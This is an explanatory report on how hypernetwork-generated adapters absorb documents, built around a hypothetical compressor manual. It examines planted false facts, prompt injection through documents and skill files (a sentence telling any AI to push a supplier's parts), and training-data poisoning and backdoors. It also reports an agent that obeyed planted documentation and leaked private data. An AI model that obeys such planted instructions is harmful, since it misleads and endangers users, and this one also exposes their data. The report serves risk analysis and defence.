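These experiments were meant to help models accept corrections. A score of 46.4% is poor for that purpose, but the same resistance gives some protection against false documents. This protection is unintended and depends on how well the base model knows the subject. The hypernetwork cannot distinguish a correction from a false claim, so boosting strengthens the effect of both.

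The protection is also weakest where people most need it. A mechanic would notice an assistant that got the formula for water wrong, but could easily accept a wrong pressure limit for a particular compressor. The base model might have a general idea that workshop compressors run at around 10 bar, but it is unlikely to have a firm answer for this one. Going by KID-Bench, the 16-bar figure on page 31 would meet little resistance, provided that the adapter stored the number at all. (KID-Bench contains no test of this kind, with one false line in a long and otherwise accurate manual.)

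The danger may be somewhat lower in long documents. Cheng and colleagues joined documents in groups of three, each contradicting a different well-known fact, and generated one adapter from each group. The plain adapter overrode 3 of the 18 facts, and Conflict-Aware Internalization overrode 8. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower success to the limited capacity of a rank-8 adapter. If so, the false line in the manual would have to share that capacity with forty pages of accurate text.

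Cheng and colleagues warn that their methods could be misused, because an attacker who chooses the document can now steer a model towards falsehoods more easily than with a prompt alone. Their results only partly support this. On Gemma, a boosted adapter beat a document placed in the prompt on deep conflicts, by 71.0% to 63.8%. But when the prompt also included an instruction to trust the document, its success rate on medium and deep conflicts rose to 99.2%. Even without that instruction, Mistral followed a false document in its prompt on 98.3% of 60 conflict questions. A plain adapter was less likely than a prompt to make either model repeat a false replacement for a well-known fact.

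Another advantage of the prompt is that the model can name it as a source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the system prompt of an unmodified Qwen3-8B. The model went along with the false fact in 30% of its responses, but it did so without naming the prompt as the source in only 8% of its responses. A mechanic who reads "according to the supplied manual, 16 bar" knows to check the figure in the manual. An adapter leaves no text in the prompt for the model to name.

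### When the prompt and the adapter disagree

The first section described an operator who corrects a document in the prompt but forgets the adapter made from the old version. In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar conflict between prompt and adapter using SHINE, the hypernetwork that adds memory tokens to a document, with Qwen3-8B as the base model. They collected 3,268 facts that the base model could recall correctly. For each one, they put a false statement in the prompt and a different false statement in the adapter, then asked the model about the fact. In one example, the base model could recall that Saudi Arabia is in Asia, but it answered Europe when the false statement in the prompt placed the country in Antarctica and the one in the adapter placed it in Europe.

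| Source of the answer | Share of cases | Average prior strength |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 57.10% | 0.842 |
| Adapter | 27.20% | 0.885 |
| Base model | 8.75% | 0.962 |
| None of the three | 6.95% | 0.894 |

Prior strength is the probability that the base model, without either false statement, gave to the first token of the correct answer. It was highest when the model kept its original answer, as Cheng and colleagues would expect. The model had originally answered all of these questions correctly, but it still gave one of the two false answers in 84% of cases.

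Zheng and colleagues tested whether the model followed the prompt more often than the adapter because the prompt's false statements were more plausible. They exchanged the two statements in every case, and the totals hardly changed. The model followed the prompt 1,866 times before the exchange and 1,786 times after it, and followed the adapter 889 times before and 989 times after. In the cases where it had originally followed the prompt, it switched to the prompt's new statement 71% of the time and kept the old statement, now in the adapter, 22% of the time. The model's choice therefore depended more on where a statement was placed than on its content.

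The results were less clear in the cases where the model had followed the adapter. After the statements were swapped, the model gave the adapter's new statement in 46% of these cases and kept the old one, now in the prompt, in 40%.

This only partly reassures an operator who corrects just the prompt. When one of the two statements won, it was the adapter's about a third of the time. That rate could be lower if the correction were a true fact that the base model had also learned in training, since the prompt and the base model would then support the same answer. For an obscure pressure limit, the base model would add little support. Zheng and colleagues tested neither situation, because both of the statements they supplied were always false.

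They also found a way to make the model more likely to follow either the prompt or the adapter. On 1,000 examples, they recorded how each source changed the model's activations just before it answered, then averaged the changes for each source. Adding a multiple of either average to the activations made the model more likely to give that source's answer. In principle, an operator could use this to make corrected text prevail over an old adapter, but someone with control of the running model could also use it to favour the adapter.

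### How far a planted fact reaches

A person who believed the tank could take 16 bar would use that figure in other decisions, such as which relief valve to order. To do the same, a model must be able to combine a fact in the adapter with facts from elsewhere.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, SHINE was very poor at combining a fact from the adapter with one from the base model. For example, the base model contained the fact that Havana is the capital of Cuba, and the adapter contained the statement that an invented record, the Pruthglyth Dossier, was solely about Havana. Asked which record concerned only the capital of Cuba, the model answered "Havana". Across 800 problems where the base model supplied the first fact and the adapter the second, the model gave the intermediate answer 95% of the time and the final answer 3% of the time. When the adapter supplied the first fact and the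 base model the second, it gave the final answer 0.25% of the time. With the new fact in the prompt instead of the adapter, it succeeded 80% to 83% of the time.

In the one combination that seemed to work, the adapter supplied the first fact and the prompt the second, and the model gave the right final answer 96% of the time. Accuracy fell below 2% when Zheng and colleagues added a parallel set of facts with different names to every problem. Each original problem had contained only one possible answer of the right kind, so the model could find it without connecting the facts.

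The model also tended to confuse the subjects of parallel facts. One adapter contained the statements that the invented Zheoth Corpus was about Johann Sebastian Bach and that another invented record was about Ada Lovelace. When asked where the subject of the Zheoth Corpus was born, the model replied "Ada Lovelace". Across all problems of this type, it named the correct record's subject about as often as the other record's. The adapter's effect seems to have depended on the kind of question and very little on which record the question was about.

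These results suggest that the false 16 bar limit might never affect the model's answer about which relief valve to choose for the compressor, because the model would have to combine that figure from the adapter with general knowledge about valves. But if the supplier's manual covered two compressors, the false limit for one could turn up in an answer about the other.

Doc-to-LoRA performed much better on the 50 combined questions in KID-Bench. In one, a document placed a fictional company in Portland, Oregon, and the model had to supply the capital of Oregon. The plain adapter succeeded on 68% of these questions with Gemma and 78% with both Mistral and Qwen. The two studies used different hypernetworks and questions, and no test seems to cover both systems. A deployer therefore shouldn't rely on SHINE's failure as a safeguard.

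Whether the model repeats a false document can also depend on how the question is worded. KID-Bench has two or three wordings of the question for each of its 72 contradicted facts. With the plain Gemma adapter, the model gave the document's answer to every wording for 32 facts, to only some wordings for 14, and to none for 26. An operator who tests the assistant with a single question could get the correct pressure limit, while a mechanic who words the question differently gets the false one.

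### How deeply trained-in facts hold

Researchers know more about false facts implanted by gradient training. In April 2025 a team at Anthropic described synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a claim as true, and researchers then train a second model on them. The method was intended for safety research, for example to give a model a false belief about its circumstances and see whether it then misbehaves.

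In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well implanted false claims hold up, using 24 claims implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each claim, they trained the model on about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from believable news events to the obviously false statement that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

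One model was trained on the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. It used the false temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. A system prompt asserting the same claim had similar effects on such tasks. Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and they had a second AI model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had only a prompt often gave up the claim, while the trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model.

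When Slocum and colleagues gave a trained reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens to examine its answer critically, the longer reasoning had almost no effect either. In one transcript, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice but still answered 450°F.

Belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge was less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A claim's plausibility to the base model before training predicted most measures of success fairly well, with an r² of about 0.6. This matches the pattern in KID-Bench, although the two methods change the weights in very different ways. The apparent credibility of the sources made little difference, and removing well-known people and institutions from the documents did not weaken the belief.

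Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. Probes trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted claims as true. Probes trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended. A mistaken pressure limit is probably closer in plausibility to those events than to a new law of gravity, so these probes might miss it too.

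Nobody appears to have tested a generated adapter against these challenges, but two findings suggest that its facts would be shallower. A user's objection is part of the prompt, and in the SHINE experiments the model usually followed the prompt over the adapter. The adapter is also generated from a single document. When Slocum and colleagues replaced their varied documents with paraphrases of one text, the model still answered direct questions with the false fact, but applied it much less in indirect reasoning. They could implant strong beliefs with a rank-1 adapter by training it for ten passes over the documents instead of one, so an adapter's small size isn't the obstacle.

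A hypernetwork takes much less effort, however. It needs one document and less than a second, while synthetic document fine-tuning typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents and a training run to produce the false belief. Even a shallow belief is enough to mislead a mechanic who asks once and has no reason to challenge the answer.

Well-known facts may not stay hard to overwrite. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, a marked part of the prompt stated its fact. They then used that part of the prompt to give the model facts it had not seen in training. On simple questions, the model treated these facts as its own knowledge 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Its answers held up less well under repeated objections than those of models trained on a single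 fact.

Sutradhar and Roger's method leaves the fact in the prompt and produces no adapter, so it is only indirect evidence about hypernetworks. But it suggests that a model can learn to accept contradictions in general, without separate training for each fact. If developers trained a hypernetwork on documents that contradict its base model, it might learn to produce the larger margins that Cheng and colleagues now add afterwards. Developers would have a good commercial reason to train it this way, because customers want a revised manual to replace the old one.

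## Can a document plant instructions as well as facts?

A document can probably plant instructions too, but there appears to be no published test of prompt injection through a generated adapter. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions in text it was only meant to read. The risk with adapters is an inference from how developers train hypernetworks, and it is stronger for some systems than for others. Doc-to-LoRA, trained mostly on factual questions, carries instructions poorly. Several newer hypernetworks, trained on procedures and rules, generally carry them at least as well as a prompt does.

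Suppose someone adds a sentence to page 12 of the compressor manual, telling any AI system that reads it to recommend the supplier's own spare parts whatever the mechanic asks for. That sentence could affect every answer about repairs, while the false 16 bar on page 31 mainly affects answers about pressure.

### From context distillation to obedience

Context distillation copies the base model's answers whole, and its formula has no separate terms for what the document reported and what it ordered. If d is the accurate manual and i the planted sentence, the target is

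p(y | x, d + i)

If the base model follows i when the text is in its prompt, that behavior is part of this target. Suppose, with invented figures, that the base model recommends the supplier's parts in 80% of its answers when the altered manual is in the prompt. An adapter that stored the service intervals but not the instruction might lead to that recommendation 2% of the time, which gives a divergence of about 2.63. An adapter that reproduced the instruction 70% of the time would have a divergence of about 0.03, which is far better by the only measure that training uses.

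In practice, a document can plant an instruction only if the base model follows that instruction when it is in the prompt, and the hypernetwork reproduces that behavior for a document it has never processed.

There is good evidence that models obey instructions planted in documents they read. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested agents that had broad access to a user's data by giving them documentation containing planted instructions. One commercially deployed agent followed the instructions and sent out private data in up to 85% of cases.

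*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) examined the step of ordinary distillation in which a model writes questions about a document and answers them. When the text contained a passage that looked like an instruction, such as a refusal template or a block of policy, the answering model obeyed it 88% of the time on average. Compliance was highest when the instruction conflicted with the task, and in those cases larger models complied more often. The answers then become training data, so the next model learns from the obedient answers without seeing the instruction.

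A hypernetwork writes no questions when a document arrives, so this failure can't occur then, but it could have occurred when the hypernetwork's training data was written. Gemma 2 2B wrote the answers used to train Doc-to-LoRA, with a passage, usually from the web, in its prompt. If some of those passages contained instructions and Gemma obeyed them, the hypernetwork learned to reproduce the result. Charakorn and colleagues describe a length limit for the passages but no filter for embedded instructions.

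Developers can train a model to give text from untrusted sources less authority than the operator's instructions, which Alimaskina and colleagues list among the known defences. If the base model ignores the sentence on page 12, a faithful hypernetwork should reproduce that behaviour too, which would protect the operator. This protection depends on the base model being able to identify where the sentence came from as it reads, and an instruction already written into the weights has no label marking it as part of a supplier's manual.

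The argument is also weaker for instructions that apply only in certain circumstances. Distillation copies behaviour on the questions used in training, and Doc-to-LoRA's questions were always about the passage. An instruction that takes effect only when a user asks about something else would leave all those answers unchanged, so the hypernetwork would have had almost no training in encoding it.

### A question stored in the weights

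Charakorn and colleagues tested whether Doc-to-LoRA can carry a request. They reversed the usual arrangement on SQuAD, generating the adapter from the question and putting the passage in the prompt. The model could read the passage, but the question was available only through its weights.

| In the prompt | In the adapter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question | (no adapter) | 0.886 | 0.876 |
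| Question | Passage | 0.740 | 0.720 |
| Passage | Question | 0.587 | 0.044 |
| Question | (no adapter) | 0.185 | 0.205 |

With the question written into the adapter, the model's output contained about 59% of the words in the reference answer, but only about 4% of the output's words came from that answer. Charakorn and colleagues find the 59% recall encouraging because it is well above the base model's 18.5% without the passage.

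That comparison is generous because SQuAD's answers are phrases copied from the passage. A model that can't see the question could get high recall, though very low precision, just by restating the passage. The results table omits the obvious control, which is the base model given the passage but no question.

The three published examples suggest that the adapter conveyed some of the stored question. One question asked how many Muslims had come from around the world to fight in Afghanistan. The model replied with the passage's estimate of 16,000 to 35,000 volunteers, although the passage also covered a Soviet army, a civil war and a Palestinian sheikh. Each stored query also ordered the model to output only the answer, but in all three examples it wrote full sentences, twice beginning with "The provided text states that". So the adapter conveyed what the request was about but not the rule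 about how to respond, and a planted order to recommend certain parts is more like that rule.

Better training on ordinary documents may still improve this ability as a side effect. The hypernetwork's recall on the reversed test rose from 0.385 halfway through training to 0.587 at the end, although the training was meant to teach it to store documents, not requests. The training method also mattered, since a version trained on the text of answers instead of the base model's scores reached only 0.235 at the halfway point.

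Agent tasks show the weakness more clearly. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a published Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork to convert instructions into adapters for tasks such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house. The agent's success rate was close to zero. If the maintenance company used Doc-to-LoRA as released, the sentence on page 12 would probably have little effect.

### Hypernetworks trained on instructions

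Wen and colleagues then trained the same hypernetwork further. They collected successful runs in which an agent had its instructions in the prompt. They then removed the instructions and trained the hypernetwork to generate adapters that led to the same actions. In use, the agent gets up to ten attempts at a task. After each failure, a supervisor model writes advice, and the hypernetwork turns the system prompt, some worked examples and the advice into a new adapter.

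On ALFWorld, the simulated house, the agent succeeded on an average of 92.7% of tasks with adapters, compared with 78.8% with an established method that keeps the advice in the prompt. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rates were 49.0% and 30.8%. To rule out differences in the advice as the cause, Wen and colleagues also gave both methods the same advice on tasks that both had failed at first. The agent still solved more of these tasks with the adapters.

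Wen and colleagues also gave JSON schemas, which are formal rules for how a program should structure its data, to the hypernetwork they had trained on household chores in ALFWorld. The model followed the schemas more reliably with the resulting adapters than with the schemas in its prompt or with adapters from the original Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork. This is the best available evidence that a hypernetwork can learn to carry instructions in general, beyond the kind it was trained on.

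Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSkill*, applied the idea to skills, which are text files of instructions for an AI agent on how to carry out a type of task. Their hypernetwork follows the design of SHINE. They trained it first on about 171,000 skill files from GitHub, to let a model reproduce each file from its adapter, and then on 737 recordings of a stronger model completing tasks. An 8-billion-weight model completed 74.3% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar settings with the skill in an adapter, compared with 52.9% with the same skill in its prompt. In unfamiliar settings, it completed 69.4% with the adapter and 56.0% with the prompt.

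Part of that gain depends on a setting. Yu and colleagues multiplied the adapter by 0.6, the best of the nine values they tried in the familiar settings. At full strength, success in those settings was 63.6%, and at 1.2 times full strength it fell to 22.9%, well below the 43.6% of the base model with no skill at all. The second round of training also used the same small library of eight skills as the tests. LatentSkill therefore shows that adapters can hold detailed procedures, but says less about whether an unfamiliar instruction in a new file would work. (Rewording the skills lowered success only to 67.9%, so the hypernetwork had learned more than their exact text.)

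Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Parametric Skills* that SHINE, with only its general training, did not preserve skill files faithfully. This suggests that training on ordinary documents prepares a system poorly for storing instructions. They trained further on about 101,000 skills and gave extra weight to code, procedural steps and behavioural instructions, because these may take up only a small part of a file. On ALFWorld, adapters scored 18 to 66 percentage points higher than prompts, depending on the base model. On SkillEval, which tests skills in more realistic agent work, the advantage was between 0.04 and 6.4 points.

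Adapters can also change what a model refuses to do. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained a hypernetwork on written safety policies covering subjects such as violence, privacy and misinformation. On a set of harmful requests, a 7-billion-weight model gave safe responses 80.0% of the time on its own, 93.6% with the policies in its prompt and 97.6% with the generated adapter. The adapter made the same small set of changes in every layer, so the effect did not need a large or finely tuned adapter. The hypernetwork could handle new combinations of policies, but each policy had appeared in its training.

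| System and test | Text in the prompt | Text in an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| vSFT, ALFWorld | 78.8% | 92.7% |
| vSFT, WebShop | 30.8% | 49.0% |
| LatentSkill, ALFWorld, familiar settings | 52.9% | 74.3% |
| LatentSkill, questions answered by search | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Parametric Skills, ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 93.4% |
| Parametric Skills, SkillEval, Qwen3-8B | 42.5 | 48.9 |
| Compliance2LoRA, safe responses, 7B model | 93.6% | 97.6% |

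These results show that a small adapter has room for instructions, which removes one reason to doubt that a document can plant them. But in every case the operator wanted the model to follow the instructions, and the files contained little else. A one-sentence instruction in forty pages about an air compressor is a harder case, because the hypernetwork would have to pick it out and encode it strongly enough to affect the model's behavior.

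Developers have a reason to make it easier for documents to plant instructions. Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates for internalization", and a company could reasonably want one hypernetwork to process both its manuals and its rules for the model. That hypernetwork would have learned to change the model's behavior according to instructions in its input. It would process a supplier's manual in the same way as the company's own rules, and nothing would indicate which of them the model should obey.

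### Instructions that nobody can read

Yu and colleagues present LatentSkill's adapters as a "less exposed" way to store skills. A company that has spent months writing a procedure may not want it in a prompt, where a user could persuade the model to print it. The adapter can also be stored and used without the original skill file.

Skills are harder to review in an adapter than in a prompt. A reviewer who reads an agent's prompt can see every skill in it, including any line that doesn't belong. If the skill is in an adapter, the reviewer needs the source file, and part of LatentSkill's convenience is that users can discard that file. Many skills also come from strangers. Zhao and colleagues collected theirs partly from public sites such as GitHub and npm, a repository for JavaScript software, and describe removing files that were invalid or uninformative.

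Storing a skill file in an adapter may also protect its text less than expected. Yu and colleagues tested an attack that asks the model to reproduce its skill, but they report task success during the attack (70.0% on ALFWorld with an adapter and 48.6% with a prompt), not how much of the skill the model revealed. The first stage of training taught the hypernetwork to make adapters that let a model recite the file, so the right request might still recover much of it.

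In another test, they appended a malicious instruction to the prompt, worded as an override of the system's orders. Success on ALFWorld fell from 52.9% to 8.6% when the skill was in the prompt and from 74.3% to 38.6% when it was in an adapter. The adapter's greater resistance is a benefit if the skill is trustworthy. But if the malicious instruction were in the skill file, the same resistance might make it harder for an operator to override it in the prompt. Nobody seems to have tested this. The SHINE experiments in the previous section suggest the opposite, because the prompt usually overrode the adapter, but they tested facts, not instructions.

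Keeping the source text would help only if a review could find the planted sentence. In *You Told Me to Do It*, none of the 15 people who reviewed the documentation under realistic conditions noticed the instructions, and neither fixed rules nor other language models could reliably tell the instructions from legitimate content. Alimaskina and colleagues had much better results with a filter that searched for suspicious keywords and patterns. It reduced average compliance from 88% to 13% and kept nearly all of the clean text. The results probably differ because Alimaskina and colleagues were interested in instruction-like text that happens to be in a document already, while *You Told Me to Do It* varied how well an attacker disguised the instruction. A keyword filter is therefore worth having for text that resembles instructions by accident, but it can't be relied on to catch instructions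 that an attacker has disguised.

### How much an attacker has to plant

Poisoning a language model's original training takes more documents than any other route discussed here, though fewer than people once assumed. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The number was roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the larger ones had trained on far more clean text. The backdoor was simple and made the model produce gibberish.

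Attacks on RAG systems need far fewer poisoned documents. According to *TRIS* (2026), an early attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five poisoned documents for each question it targeted. Newer attacks use one. The document in *ToxicRAG* (2026) is written to look like an update to existing knowledge and contains no direct instructions, so a filter that looks for them would miss it.

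An attacker on a RAG system still has to get the document retrieved. This usually means anticipating the user's question, and many attacks copy that question into the document, which makes them easy to filter. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided the copying in *CamoDocs* by hiding hostile text among harmless passages. They found that defences which discard many documents can reduce the attack's success, but also make answers that depend on retrieval substantially worse.

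With a generated adapter, one document can be the entire input. The reason is visible in the notation H(c). The hypernetwork's own weights are already fixed when the document c arrives, so c alone determines how this adapter differs from any other. In ordinary training on N documents of equal size, each contributes about 1/N of the signal, and the other documents pull against a poisoned one. Here N is 1. Once the adapter is attached, it takes part in every answer, so the attacker doesn't have to predict what the mechanic will ask. (Parametric RAG is an exception, because a retriever still decides which adapters to attach.)

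A longer document doesn't necessarily weaken a planted sentence. Doc-to-LoRA generates a block of adapter weights for each chunk of a document and adds these blocks together rather than averaging them. The block for the chunk with the planted sentence would therefore have the same strength in a forty-page manual as in a ten-page one, although the other blocks might interfere with it. Within its chunk, the sentence does compete with the surrounding text for the block's eight ranks, and Cheng and colleagues found that planted false facts succeeded less often when three documents shared an adapter.

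Where a system writes training questions about each document, some passages can draw far more questions than others. Alimaskina and colleagues added a line before an inconspicuous paragraph, calling it the most important passage in the excerpt. The share of generated questions that drew on the paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. They also scattered copies of a fragment of web-page code through three collections of documents. More than half of the generated questions drew on the fragment in many cases, and up to 94% did in the worst, depending on the model and the type of question requested. Microfitting might have this weakness, because it trains on forty synthetic questions about each document. Doc-to-LoRA would not have it in this form, because it generates no questions when it processes a document.

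| Route | Documents needed | What else has to happen | Where the text remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | About 250 in one study | The developer collects them | Training data, if kept |
| RAG | Five per question, or one in newer attacks | The retriever selects them | Index and prompt |
| An agent's notes | One note, in principle | The agent records the text | Notes and prompt |
| Generated adapter | One, in principle | The operator converts it, and the hypernetwork carries the instruction | Source file, if kept |

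The last row has the lowest requirement on paper and the least evidence behind it. An attacker who controls only the document also has no control over the hypernetwork, which learned from millions of other texts what kinds of change to make. If it never learned to write instructions into an adapter, a cleverly worded page won't easily make it do so. The damage is limited in scope as well. Poisoned training data affects everyone who uses the model, while one poisoned manual affects the people whose requests go through its adapter. (An attacker who can alter the adapter file or the hypernetwork has other options, which a later section covers.)

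### How long an instruction lasts

An adapter made from the altered manual keeps its effect until someone replaces it, even if the company has since corrected or deleted the file.

Agents complicate this because they produce some of their own source text. Many keep notes between attempts, and a note that repeats a planted instruction can bring it back in a later session. In vSFT, the supervisor writes its advice after reading a record of the failed attempt, including whatever the agent saw. WebShop's pages are simulated, but on a real shopping site a seller writes the product descriptions. An instruction in one of them could pass into the supervisor's advice and from there into the agent's weights, without anyone having chosen to convert a document. (Wen and colleagues ran no security test, so this follows only from the design.)

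In the basic version of vSFT, such an instruction would not last long. The system keeps a limited list of recent advice and drops the oldest piece when a new one arrives. Each new adapter replaces the previous one, so an instruction disappears from the weights once it has left the list.

Merging removes that limit. Wen and colleagues combined the adapters from many successful tasks into one and attached it permanently. On a different set of tasks, the agent then did better than the basic system had on its first attempt. The improvement was much smaller when they summarised the advice as text and kept it in the prompt instead. A planted instruction might also carry over to new tasks more strongly through the weights than through the prompt. The merging method offers some protection because it discards small changes and those that conflict with the majority, so an instruction found in only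 one adapter could easily be lost.

After each task that the system judges successful, Zhao and colleagues turn the record into a new skill and blend its adapter into a shared one as a moving average, so older material fades but never quite vanishes. If each merge kept 90% of the existing adapter (an invented figure), an instruction absorbed once would still have about 48% of its original strength after seven more merges. The success check would stop an instruction that made the agent fail, but not an instruction to prefer one supplier's parts, provided that the parts fitted.

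An adapter may still influence a model for a time after it is detached, because servers that use prefix caching save the results of reading a text and reuse them. Wen and colleagues computed such results with an adapter for ALFWorld household tasks attached, then had the base model continue from them without the adapter on 13 unrelated measures of long-text performance. The average score barely changed, from 44.3 to 45.6, but individual scores fell by as much as 14 points and rose by as much as 19. The test was about compatibility and contained no hostile instruction. Still, an operator who removes a suspect adapter should also clear any saved data that the model computed while the adapter was attached.

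## Does absorbing harmless text change unrelated behaviour?

Absorbing a harmless text can make a model worse at answering questions that have nothing to do with it. In a test of Doc-to-LoRA, an adapter made from a single irrelevant sentence halved the base model's score. There appears to be no published test of whether an adapter made from an ordinary document also changes what a model refuses to do. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, but generated adapters come from a different kind of training, so they may not have the same effect.

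### The interference test

Charakorn and colleagues took questions from the SQuAD reading test and replaced each question's passage with an unrelated text, either the sentence "You are a useful assistant" or a book chapter of about 4,000 tokens from Project Gutenberg, an online library. Neither text helps answer the questions, so the model has to rely on what it already knows. An adapter with no side effects would leave the score unchanged.

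| Irrelevant text | Base model, text in prompt | Doc-to-LoRA adapter | Ordinary distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line assistant prompt | 0.201 | 0.096 | 0.211 |
| Book chapter | 0.175 | 0.126 | 0.203 |

All the scores are low because a small model can answer few SQuAD questions without the passage. Doc-to-LoRA still lowered the score by 52% with the one-line prompt and by 28% with the chapter. Ordinary context distillation, using ten generated questions about each text, did not lower it.

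Charakorn and colleagues suspect that adapters spoil answers on other subjects because of the training data. Every training question was about the document that the hypernetwork had just processed, so training did not penalise adapters for doing this. The hypernetwork may have learned to make adapters that push every answer towards the document.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because ordinary distillation also used only questions about the text. Distillation may do less harm because it stores less. In the earlier SQuAD comparison, it recovered much less of the in-prompt performance than Doc-to-LoRA did.

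A further cause may be something that all Doc-to-LoRA adapters share. The adapter made from the one-line prompt did more damage than the one made from a chapter, even though five words gave it almost nothing to store. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) explains that part of every Doc-to-LoRA adapter is the same whatever the document, and Yang and colleagues found that generated adapters have a much stronger direction in common than fine-tuned ones. If this common part causes most of the fall, an adapter made from the compressor manual would have much the same side effects as one made from a cookery book, but nobody seems to have tested this.

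The result may also overstate the problem. The hypernetwork was trained on SQuAD questions, always paired with the right passage, so interference could be worse on questions in this style than on others. Long-winded answers also lower the score, even when correct.

Derehag, of the AI memory company MidBrain, examined the wrong answers that Gemma 2 2B gave about a passage it had absorbed. Among questions that the model could answer with the passage in its prompt, 46% of the adapter's errors matched the answer to a different question about the same passage, compared with 10% for the base model without the passage. If something similar happens with unrelated questions, a mechanic who asks about a forklift's tyre pressure could get a figure from the compressor manual.

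### Several documents at once

Interference grows quickly when an operator attaches several adapters at once. Derehag gave Gemma 2 2B the adapter for the right passage, then added adapters for seven unrelated ones, and the F1 score fell from 0.740 to 0.198. Shrinking each of the eight adapters to about 35% of its strength raised the score only to 0.301. With text in the prompt instead of adapters, the model scored 0.870, and its accuracy stayed fairly stable as Derehag added irrelevant passages.

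Removing the unrelated adapters partway through the computation helped if it happened early enough. When all eight adapters were active in the first eight layers and only the right one after that, the score was 0.611. With sixteen adapters, the same procedure gave 0.111. Derehag also trained probes on the model's activations to identify which adapter belonged to the question. The probes worked best around layers 6 to 10, but by then the unrelated adapters had already begun to affect the answer.

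A test with MidBrain's own memory system shows how this could affect a product. With excerpts from past conversations in its prompt, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 37.6% of four-option questions about users' preferences. When Derehag added a separate adapter for each of the system's longer-term memories about the user, accuracy fell to 27.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The memories were supposed to help, and they did slightly when the system turned them into a single adapter (39.1%) or scaled the separate adapters down (38.7%).

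Fine-tuned adapters, which are made without a hypernetwork, also interfere with one another. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for each document by distillation and averaged the adapters of the documents that a search retrieved. Accuracy on questions about company accounts fell from 34.5% with one retrieved passage to 4.9% with three. However, the interference test suggests that a single fine-tuned adapter does less damage to unrelated answers than a single generated one.

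### Training with unrelated questions

Charakorn and colleagues propose adding unrelated questions to the hypernetwork's training data. They also mention two methods from model-editing research. One restricts changes to directions that existing knowledge does not use, and the other confines each change to a small part of the weights.

Diao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-Atom*, tried training with unrelated questions. Their system splits a document into separate facts and makes a tiny adapter for each. When a question arrives, a router selects the relevant adapters and combines them. The training data includes decoy questions that mention the document's subjects but that the document can't answer. For these questions, the training program adds a penalty on the size of the combined adapter:

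penalty = Σ over adapted matrices of ( ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² )

The penalty is zero only if every entry of A and B is zero, in which case the base model runs unchanged.

Diao and colleagues then paired documents with unrelated questions and told the model to reply "unanswerable" when the document didn't contain the answer. Across thirteen sets of questions, Gemma scored between 1 and 14.5 out of 100 with the published Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork, and between 58 and 97.5 with Doc-to-Atom. Doc-to-Atom also scored higher on every set with Qwen3-4B, but its lowest score there was 17.6.

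There is no score for the base model alone, so it isn't clear how much of Doc-to-LoRA's failure comes from the adapter. Doc-to-Atom was also less accurate on ordinary SQuAD questions, with an F1 of 59.7 compared with 73.2 for the published Doc-to-LoRA, although their averages over all the sets were almost equal. The "unanswerable" test measures whether the model admits that an answer is missing, which is one small part of honesty. It doesn't measure whether the model would refuse a dangerous request.

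### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Concern about refusals goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long superseded, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Their harmless data included Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions with helpful answers. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful requests in eleven categories, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5.

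Both models became noticeably less safe after training on harmless data, though the effect was smaller than with deliberately harmful data. Training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any request. Qi and colleagues suggest that training on harmless data may make the model forget its safety training as its weights change, or that training it to be helpful may work against its training to refuse.

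*HyperSafe* (2026) still reports this problem, with harmful-answer rates of 1–5% before LoRA fine-tuning and 19–31% after it. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that protecting selected weights is not enough, because safety behaviour depends on many directions in the weights at once. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on another task. Its average vulnerability score across four kinds of attack, where lower is safer, was 53.8 with no weights frozen and still 18.4 with half of them frozen.

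Doc-to-LoRA changes only one matrix in each layer, the down-projection. Kim and colleagues' result suggests this might reduce the damage to refusals but would not rule it out.

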